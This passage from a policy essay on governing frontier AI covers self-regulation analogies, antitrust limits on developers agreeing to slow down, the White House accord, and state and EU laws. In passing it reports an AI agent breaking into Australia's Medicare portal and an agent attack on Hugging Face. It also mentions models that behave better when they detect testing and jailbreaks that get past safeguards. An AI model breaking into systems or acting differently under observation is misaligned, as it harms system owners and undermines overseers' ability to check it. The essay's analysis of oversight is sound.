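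Those powers didn't stop two of the biggest frauds in American history. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran his from a firm that FINRA and its predecessor had overseen for decades. But the fraud was in his investment advice business, which FINRA had no legal power to inspect. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board found that staff had received warnings about Stanford from at least five sources but had hesitated, partly because they weren't sure that certificates from an offshore bank counted as securities.

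An AI watchdog could easily have the same gap in its authority. If its authority began only when a developer released a model, it would have no power over a more dangerous model that the developer was using internally.

FINRA has trouble with ordinary misconduct too. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely to commit further misconduct as the average adviser was to commit any. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA publishes disciplinary records, but many firms were evidently willing to hire advisers with bad ones.

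Giving a private body strong powers also leads to legal trouble. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it was probably unconstitutional for a private body to shut down a business without prior government review. A private AI body with the power to block a release might need a government agency to review its decisions quickly.

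In 2004 the SEC also tried a voluntary programme, which let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed".

### When promises lead to action

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied what makes self-regulation effective. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had promised the government that they would look for and report their own violations.

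Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. Plants that made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to keep it, perhaps because a threatened company will promise whatever ends the threat. Plants with a bad record of obeying the law were also less likely to follow through.

So regular inspection seems to support self-regulation, while a pledge made under pressure during a crisis may have little effect. The result on bad records is a problem for AI, because a voluntary body will probably have the least effect on the developers that most need to change.

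### Would INPO's methods work for AI?

The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, concludes that effective programmes have an outside threat that makes members comply, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. INPO's members also shared a reputation, and inspectors could measure the hazards. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

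AI developers share a reputation, so a disaster at one would probably bring new laws for all. But they can also gain customers from each other's troubles. Suppose a serious accident at developer B would do A 10 units of harm through lost public trust and new rules, but bring it 15 units of benefit in business from B's former customers. A would gain 5 overall, so it has no selfish reason to help B prevent the accident. When INPO began, most nuclear companies sold electricity to customers who couldn't switch, so an accident at one would have harmed the others without bringing them new business. AI developers would be in the same position in a catastrophe big enough to close the whole industry, but after smaller accidents they could often gain customers from each other.

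A shared reputation can also lead an industry to improve its image instead of reducing the harm it causes. King and Lenox point out that overfishing hurts fishermen directly, while pollution hurts chemical companies mainly through what people think of them. A trade association can therefore help chemical companies by improving public opinion without reducing pollution.

Competition alone may not destroy a self-regulatory body, since INPO survived when many reactors started selling power in competitive markets. Secrecy is probably the bigger obstacle for AI developers. Nuclear companies run a small number of well-known reactor designs, so they can lend each other inspectors without revealing much, but an engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn things worth billions of dollars. Oil companies had the same worry about INPO's methods, and Michael Bromwich, then the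 head of the federal offshore drilling agency, warned that they might not want inspections to reveal their technology to each other. A similar body for AI would need permanent inspectors who don't go back to a rival, and would have to pay them enough to stay.

Measuring safety is even harder for AI developers. Nuclear inspectors can track emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, which occur often enough to show whether a plant's safety is improving or declining long before any meltdown. AI developers could track some equivalents, such as how often an agent exceeds its permissions. But a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test, and there is no agreed scale for how close a model is to doing something catastrophic.

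Outsiders would not have discovered that Responsible Care wasn't reducing pollution if the law hadn't required every plant, member or not, to report its emissions. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is currently one of those industries. A compulsory public record of AI incidents would be useful even if the government left everything else to the industry, because it would let people check whether the industry's self-regulatory body was working.

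The founders of the Standards Authority could copy the nuclear companies by creating a jointly owned insurer that covered only members in good standing. Losing coverage would be a weak threat to a developer rich enough to pay for its own accidents, but a stronger one if big customers required developers to have insurance.

Any such body should also stay away from lobbying. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while campaigning against stricter government rules. People in the industry told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the standards had sunk to a "lowest common denominator" that almost any company could meet. The commission recommended a safety body independent of the institute, but in 2011 the industry created its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

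The evidence is most consistent for having a regulator behind an industry body. From 2004 to 2009, offshore oil workers died at more than four times the rate in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies operated in both. European regulators required each company to show that it was managing its risks, while the American industry had spent years resisting a similar rule. Differences in the work or the sea might explain some of the gap.

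Electricity companies are a closer comparison because they also created INPO. They offered a voluntary plan for the toxic ash from their coal plants, and the federal environmental regulator held off on regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash and water.

The nuclear industry now wants the NRC to drop inspections it considers unnecessary at plants that perform well. That may save money, but plants heed INPO's private warnings partly because the NRC can act on them. No American agency licenses frontier models the way the NRC licenses reactors, and the order that froze Anthropic's models in June was improvised. It isn't clear whom an AI safety body would tell if it found problems at a developer as serious as those at Peach Bottom.

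## What may rivals agree on under competition law?

When INPO began, few of the executives who met there privately were competing for customers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do compete for customers, so any agreement between them must comply with competition law, which Americans call antitrust. This matters most for pacing, because antitrust law exists to prevent deals such as competitors agreeing to hold back their products.

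### Two tests for agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains somebody, so judges ban only the unreasonable ones, which they identify in two ways.

Judges treat some agreements, such as price fixing, dividing up customers and limiting output, as illegal per se, meaning unlawful in themselves. A company can't defend them by showing that it meant well. Felstead gives the example of two developers that agree on a minimum price for their safest models. Even if they spent all the extra money on safety research, a court could treat the agreement as ordinary price fixing.

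Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason, asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. An agreement among six developers to share the cost of a test for biological weapons knowledge would probably be lawful, because the developers would still compete on everything they sell.

Courts occasionally weigh the benefits and harms of an agreement to limit output instead of condemning it automatically. The US Supreme Court did so in a 1984 case about college football, because teams can't sell a game without first agreeing on rules. AI developers would struggle to use this exception, since each can build and sell a model without help from its rivals.

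Both tests apply only to agreements, so a developer that slows down on its own doesn't break section 1, even if it hopes its rivals will follow and they do.

The Justice Department can bring criminal charges, and it shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). State attorneys general and private customers can also sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

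### Why danger is a poor defence

An engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cut-price engineering would endanger the public. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so companies couldn't defend an agreement by saying that competition was harmful in their industry.

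AI developers can argue that a shared test improves competition by helping customers compare models. They can't safely argue that racing is too dangerous, because a court may refuse to consider that argument, even though it is the main one for agreeing to limit the pace of development.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards AI companies, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never dealt with them. But few company lawyers would want to test this through years of litigation.

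### The carmakers who agreed to be slow

Regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to delay something. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to hold back devices that reduce smog. The carmakers had presented their arrangement as a programme to share research and patents. The government alleged that they had also agreed that none would install a device before the others.

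In 1964 the carmakers told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices made by outside suppliers, and the carmakers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

The carmakers settled later in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the facts. An AI pause would have the opposite purpose, because developers would be delaying a product to make it safer. But the carmakers also said they needed more time for technical work, and California could tell they were exaggerating only because suppliers outside the agreement had working devices. If every leading AI developer joined a pause, a regulator might have no comparable outside developer to help it check such claims.

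### From warnings to pauses

The ratings below apply the two tests to the five safety tasks. They are rough, because the risk depends on the details of each agreement.

| Task | Likely test | Legal risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing threats and weaknesses** | Rule of reason | Low | Passing on prices, customer data or release dates |
| **Incident reporting** | Rule of reason | Low | Revealing plans for unreleased products along with the accident |
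| **Outside auditing** | Rule of reason | Low to medium | Letting one company's failed audit halt work at the others |
| **Common tests and thresholds** | Rule of reason | Medium | Agreeing not to release models that fail, or choosing tests that shut out a newcomer |
| **Pacing** | Possibly illegal per se | High | Firm commitments and penalties for cheating |

Felstead thinks that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models, which suggests their lawyers were comfortable with at least that much.

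Common tests are riskier because companies can use them against competitors. In the early 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring tried to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American safety code. They said that plastic gave off toxic fumes in a fire, and they packed the standards body's annual meeting with people recruited to vote against it. The plastic pipes lost by four votes. In Allied Tube v. Indian Head (1988), the Supreme Court let stand an antitrust verdict against the largest steel pipe maker. Developers that designed a test that only a rival's model failed could face a similar claim.

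For pacing, much depends on how developers arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The others then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and put safeguards in place. Felstead assesses four versions of it:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement.
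- Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. This is easier to defend, especially if the tests leave the auditor no discretion, but one company's failure still cuts the output of the others.
- The developers sign a pausing agreement with each other. A court could condemn this as a limit on output without hearing their reasons.
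- The law requires the pause. Developers that obey it aren't conspiring, so they don't violate antitrust law.

Clear commitments and a way to check rivals' compliance make a pause more likely to work, but they help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Competition law can also undermine a contract that requires a developer to pay damages to a careful rival for skimping on safety, because courts generally won't enforce an illegal agreement.

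Even a small legal risk can discourage useful cooperation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that swapping safety warnings with rivals is worth $1 million to a company, but its lawyers see a 1% chance of losing a lawsuit and paying $300 million. The expected cost is $3 million, three times the benefit, so the company doesn't share its warnings.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum cautiously discussed how to detect Chinese companies copying their models, but the forum's director testified that they hadn't discussed how to stop it. If developers jointly gave the government more time with unreleased models, they would also be delaying the models' release together, which could count as limiting output.

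Antitrust law is only one reason that rivals avoid cooperating, as the same article accepts. Developers also dislike helping each other, and a legal worry gives them a respectable excuse not to.

### Amodei's proposal and the replies

By June 2026 Anthropic was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 12 September Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers had to slow the rate at which they improve their models. He didn't want them to stop training, and he expected progress to still seem fast.

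He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and its progress could become too fast for people to understand and control. He was also alarmed by the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, he believed, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. His plan had three steps:

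1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety promises, reports incidents and examines how it trains its models. Amodei compared this to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
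3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to letting the evaluators in, and antitrust law doesn't prevent this because a company can invite whomever it likes. The agreement among developers is more difficult. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations.

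OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all endorsed his call to slow down, according to Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*. On 14 September Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

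### Four customers go to court

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, Buist v. Anthropic, in a federal court in northern California. They accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want a jury trial, triple damages and a court order ending the alleged agreement.

The customers say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In a hypothetical case where 20 million people pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them, they would lose $240 million in a year. The companies could owe $720 million, because US antitrust law triples damages.

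Stan explains that the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, and say the companies made the agreement "in public". They don't allege that the safety worries are fake, and after the Professional Engineers ruling they may not need to. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

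This looks like weak proof of an agreement. Three executives said they liked an idea, but none announced how much their company would slow down or when it would start. Careful companies ask about the law before they act, so asking isn't much evidence of guilt. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it concerns something the companies had done. But he didn't mention SpaceXAI, and he may have been referring to the meetings that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been holding since July to plan their Standards Authority.

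The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. They sued six days after the essay came out, when a slowdown had hardly had time to make anyone's subscription worse. They would need evidence that better models would have arrived sooner without the alleged agreement. The companies are generally free to lobby together for new rules, and the plaintiffs don't object to that.

No ruling had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Even if the case fails, company lawyers may cite it to keep executives quiet about pacing. That would be a pity, because the public can judge an open proposal more easily than a private one.

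### Safety measure or moat?

AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect themselves from competitors.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, similarly questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, as Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports. The two requests are compatible if a company wants a slowdown and doesn't much mind how it happens. But a company could also ask for rules it doesn't expect to get and settle for the exemption.

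Chen reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without protecting the leading companies from competition. In October, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao took a similar view in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). They dismissed the companies' request as "a ruse" and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington had better leadership.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could be profitable even if AI were perfectly safe. Suppose two developers each earn 12 a year and spend 10 on improving their models to avoid losing customers to the other, leaving each with a profit of 2. If both agree to halve that spending, neither falls behind, so customers have no better alternative and each makes a profit of 7. From outside, this agreement would look much the same as one between two companies that feared a disaster and wanted to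 prevent it.

How the developers use the time they gain would be better evidence. The critics were right if the developers keep the 5 they each save as profit, but the public gets something in return if they spend it on safety work and let outsiders check.

### What the existing routes protect

Companies already have several ways to reduce their antitrust risk, and Congress is considering another.

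| Route | What it protects | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Business review letter** | A specific plan that the Justice Department says it doesn't intend to challenge | States and private plaintiffs can still sue |
| **Law on research ventures and standards bodies** | Joint research and standards work, through gentler rules and lower damages | Limits on output |
| **Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act** | Exchanging information about cyber threats and defences | Dangers unrelated to cybersecurity |
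| **Defense Production Act agreement** | Cooperation that the government arranges for national defence | Needs a willing president |
| **Proposed AI exemption** | Sharing information and delaying models to reduce listed risks | Congress hasn't passed it |

Companies can request a business review letter by describing a plan to the Justice Department and asking whether it would object. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, according to Just Security. That is too slow for an engineer who has just discovered a jailbreak, but it would suit a slower project, such as the Standards Authority's membership rules.

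The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their venture also face single rather than triple damages. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead argues that well-drafted safety projects could qualify. But the act requires a contract, so it wouldn't cover an informal phone call between researchers. It also excludes agreements that restrict output. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger.

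The act also covers standards bodies, but only those with open and balanced procedures, so an authority run by three developers might not qualify. Even if it did, the act would protect the authority, not the companies that take part in it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further by exempting the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers some of what AI developers want to share. The act should easily cover a warning about hackers stealing a model, but probably not one about a model's knowledge of biological viruses. Congress set the act to expire in September 2025 and then extended it for only short periods, so developers can't rely on it in the long term.

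Under the Defense Production Act, the president can bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement for national defence. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. The companies then have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. In 2020 the government used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Such agreements usually aim to produce or deliver more of something, so an agreement to slow AI development would be unusual. It would also need the support of a president who had refused to slow it.

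### An exemption for AI

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create the new exemption. Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the Senate in July. Earlier in the year, senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

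The bill lists dangers that companies could work on together, including theft or copying of models by hostile countries, help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself dangerously. Companies could exchange information about these dangers without asking permission. They could also agree to delay training or releasing models if they first told the Justice Department which danger they were addressing and the extent of the delay.

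If sued, a company would have to prove it had acted in good faith and only for safety, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of its conduct serving another purpose. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the dangers overall.

These safeguards have gaps. Companies would need to notify the Justice Department of a delay but not get its approval. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay, and it keeps the notice secret, so customers and smaller rivals might never learn what the companies had told the government. The bill specifically rules out using information sharing as cover for price fixing or dividing up markets, but it has no matching provision for delays.

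Under the strict test of purpose, a cautious lawyer might still advise against joining a slowdown, because any slowdown saves its members money, as the example of the two developers showed. The exemption would make an agreement legal, but the developers would still have to detect cheating and make it unprofitable. They could at least write penalties into a contract that a court might enforce.

### What Europe allows

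European Union law would also apply to the big American developers, because they sell their models there, and an exemption from Congress wouldn't protect them from it. Article 101 of the EU's main economic treaty bans agreements that have the aim or effect of restricting competition. It exempts those that bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. This leaves more room for safety agreements than Professional Engineers does, since a safer product can count as a benefit to consumers. Joint research between competitors is automatically exempt if their combined market share is 25% or less, but the leading AI developers would probably exceed that. The European Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide sales. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because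 they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement.

### Guidance or an exemption?

Companies and their critics might find it easier to agree on official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his doubts about an exemption don't mean he opposes guidance. ProMarket reports that in February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. CEI, a free-market research group, asked the agencies to address AI safety specifically.

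In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which contains anonymous answers from antitrust experts to a question about AI companies that agree to slow down. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One said industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another worried that if agencies started weighing safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh every other social goal. Several mentioned business review letters, although one of them wished for more confidence in today's antitrust agencies.

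Events a decade earlier suggest that guidance has limits. In April 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't be a roadblock to sharing information about cyber threats. Just Security reports that companies remained uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed the exemption for cyber threats. The article's writers had advised on the Schiff–Banks bill and so have a stake in this reading, but they are right that an agency's promise doesn't bind private plaintiffs.

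Guidance should therefore be enough for sharing warnings, reporting incidents and most work on audits and tests, where the companies would probably win in court anyway. It would help much less with pacing. The Buist plaintiffs could have sued even if the Justice Department had publicly approved a slowdown, so the experts who prefer guidance would leave developers exposed to similar suits. One of the experts thought developers had already shown they couldn't be trusted to prevent the dangers themselves, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance.

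## What can the state do that companies cannot do among themselves?

A legally required slowdown avoids the antitrust problem. Governments can also bind companies that would never have volunteered, inspect them without their consent, and set penalties that make cheating unprofitable.

In the payoff table from the first section, a fine of more than 2 for cutting corners would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. Unlike contract damages, a fine would apply even to companies that had signed no contract, and even when both cut corners, and nobody would have to sue a business partner to collect it.

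### When a public agency is the least bad choice

Williamson regarded public agencies as a last resort, worth trying only where markets, contracts, firms and regulated firms would all do worse. In *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999), he asked why a government doesn't hire a company to run its foreign affairs. A contractor would have stronger reasons to cut costs. But a president needs probity from diplomats above all, by which Williamson meant loyalty and honesty in carrying out the work. If a contractor slants its reports to win more business, or leaks a negotiating position, suing for damages won't repair the harm.

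Some features of public agencies that people mock are useful for such work. Officials have secure jobs, fixed pay and many rules to follow, so they gain little by cutting corners. The same features make agencies slow and expensive at other kinds of work.

Testing whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon and deciding whether to stop a release both resemble foreign affairs in this respect. The testers have to know things that governments keep secret. Anyone who can stop a release has power over billions of dollars, and shouldn't earn more by deciding one way than the other. Inventing new tests is a much worse fit for government, because it requires speed and scarce expertise.

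State authority has other drawbacks. Legislators can take years to change a law, while developers release new models every few months. Officials will be blamed for approving a dangerous model, but few people will notice if they delay a safe and useful one. Regulators may also end up serving the industry they supervise, which economists call capture, partly because both recruit from the same small group of experts. For example, one writer of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, has since joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI.

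Governments have tried or proposed four degrees of involvement.

| Form | What the government does | What a developer risks by refusing | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brokered pledge** | Brings companies together and publicises their promises | Bad publicity | White House accord |
| **Testing agreement** | Tests models that developers choose to hand over | Losing the government's help and goodwill | Agreements with the US and UK institutes |
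| **Binding duty** | Orders companies to assess risks, disclose them and report accidents | Fines | Laws in California, New York and the EU |
| **Licence or direct control** | Decides whether a model may go on sale, or runs the project itself | No release | Bills in Congress, a single national project |

### A "morally binding" accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for xAI. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The companies made four promises, detailed in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), but at first set no dates for them.

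The White House then created a task force, which adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the dates below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| Promise | Date |
|---|---|
| **Internal controls** to monitor what models can do, how well they are aligned, and whether they enter other people's systems | Timetable by 31 December 2026, minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
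| **An internal team** to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems | 31 December 2026 |
| **An independent external auditor** to assess the controls | Hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| **An independent board committee** to receive the reports and oversee the repairs | First compliance meeting by 31 January 2027, if possible |

On the last item, the companies said only that they "will aim to" have the committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

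Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The four promises don't include showing the results to the government or the public, or holding back a model that fails. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised in the accord, or had already promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

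The White House assembled a different group from the one the companies had formed themselves. xAI isn't in the Frontier Model Forum, but Musk signed the accord. So did Mark Zuckerberg, who had opposed a federal watchdog. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but aren't among the six signatories.

The voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies give some idea of what to expect. Seven companies made them in July 2023 (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*), and more joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 of the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11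 companies got zero. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have got zero, so the scores reflect openness as much as behaviour. Still, two years after the first commitments, outsiders couldn't tell whether most of the companies had kept their promise to protect model weights.

The December dates are an improvement, because anyone can see in January whether a company has named an auditor. A broken promise might also have legal consequences. American law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has often pursued companies that broke their published privacy promises. It could try the same with a developer that announced an audit and never held one. The FTC's chair is a vice chair of the task force, but Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left the FTC out when he listed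 the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

### Testing by invitation

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested models from both companies before release.

That autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards. The institutes published this finding about four weeks after the release. The tests gave Anthropic, and later the public, useful information, but neither institute could have delayed the release.

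Governments are most useful when a safety test depends on secret information. Anthropic worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to build a filter that separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from homework questions from students. A private testing firm would struggle to do this because it can't lawfully get the information needed to tell which questions are worrying.

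*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House and the leading developers agreed on a new voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026, but the government kept the text private and smaller developers complained. Secrecy makes sense for test questions, but much less for rules on who hands over which models and when. Small companies can't prepare to follow rules they haven't read, and outsiders can't check whether large companies are following them.

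### Rules with fines attached

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents. The act protects employees who report serious dangers.

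New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements and creates an office to oversee developers. The EU's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, and since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine those developers.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
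|---|---|---|---|
| **Main target** | Developers with over $500 million in sales whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train | Similar | Models that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
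| **Power to stop a release** | No | No | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |

AI developers can sign the EU's code of practice as a way of complying with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still show the Commission how it complies with the Act, whereas a company that stayed out of the White House accord would have no new obligations.

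SB 53 follows an approach the Carnegie report calls "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices, because they know the technology best, and the state checks what they claim. This lets legislators who don't yet know which rules would work collect evidence before writing stricter ones. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. But the report concludes that California needs stronger independent evaluation, more information about serious incidents, and a way to address AI that automates its own development.

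When the state enforces a company's own safety framework, it has to rely on wording the company chose. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Before SB 53, this dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation, but now the attorney general can take it to court. The law also gives every developer a reason to make its next framework vaguer.

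### Who should have heard about the Medicare breach?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't find out until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

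This is a bad result for voluntary reporting. The portal's operators most needed to know, because they could have closed the gap and checked what the agent had seen. They had no relationship with OpenAI that would have led it to tell them, and no favours to withhold if it didn't. The Frontier Model Forum's channel wouldn't have helped either, because it passes warnings between developers.

Compulsory reporting under existing laws might not have done much better. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A minor break-in probably falls outside it. Even if the definition covered one, OpenAI would have reported to California's emergency services office, not to the Australian government. Australian law requires organisations to report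 serious leaks of personal data that they hold, but a victim can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed. A legal deadline normally runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so faster reporting also depends on how closely the company watches its agents.

A useful duty would therefore cover any unauthorised entry into someone else's system, however small the damage, and require the developer to tell the owner as well as a regulator.

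The Frontier Model Forum warned at a government workshop in May against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis, and against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. Both are fair points. Developers could address the first by sending a short warning within a day or two and a full explanation later, roughly as the EU code does. As for the second, an early warning would have helped Australia only if somebody was ready to act on it, but the warning came in September, too late to help anyone in July.

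The size of the fine also matters. Suppose admitting an incident would cost a developer $20 million in lost business, and the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering one it hides. Under SB 53, the expected fine for hiding it is at most $100,000, so the developer saves money by hiding it. If the developer sells $10 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine is $300 million and the expected fine is $30 million, so admitting the incident costs less. Inspectors who raised the chance of discovery would strengthen the incentive to admit incidents in both places, but California would also need a much larger fine.

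### Permission to release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Proposal | Main feature | Main limit |
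|---|---|---|
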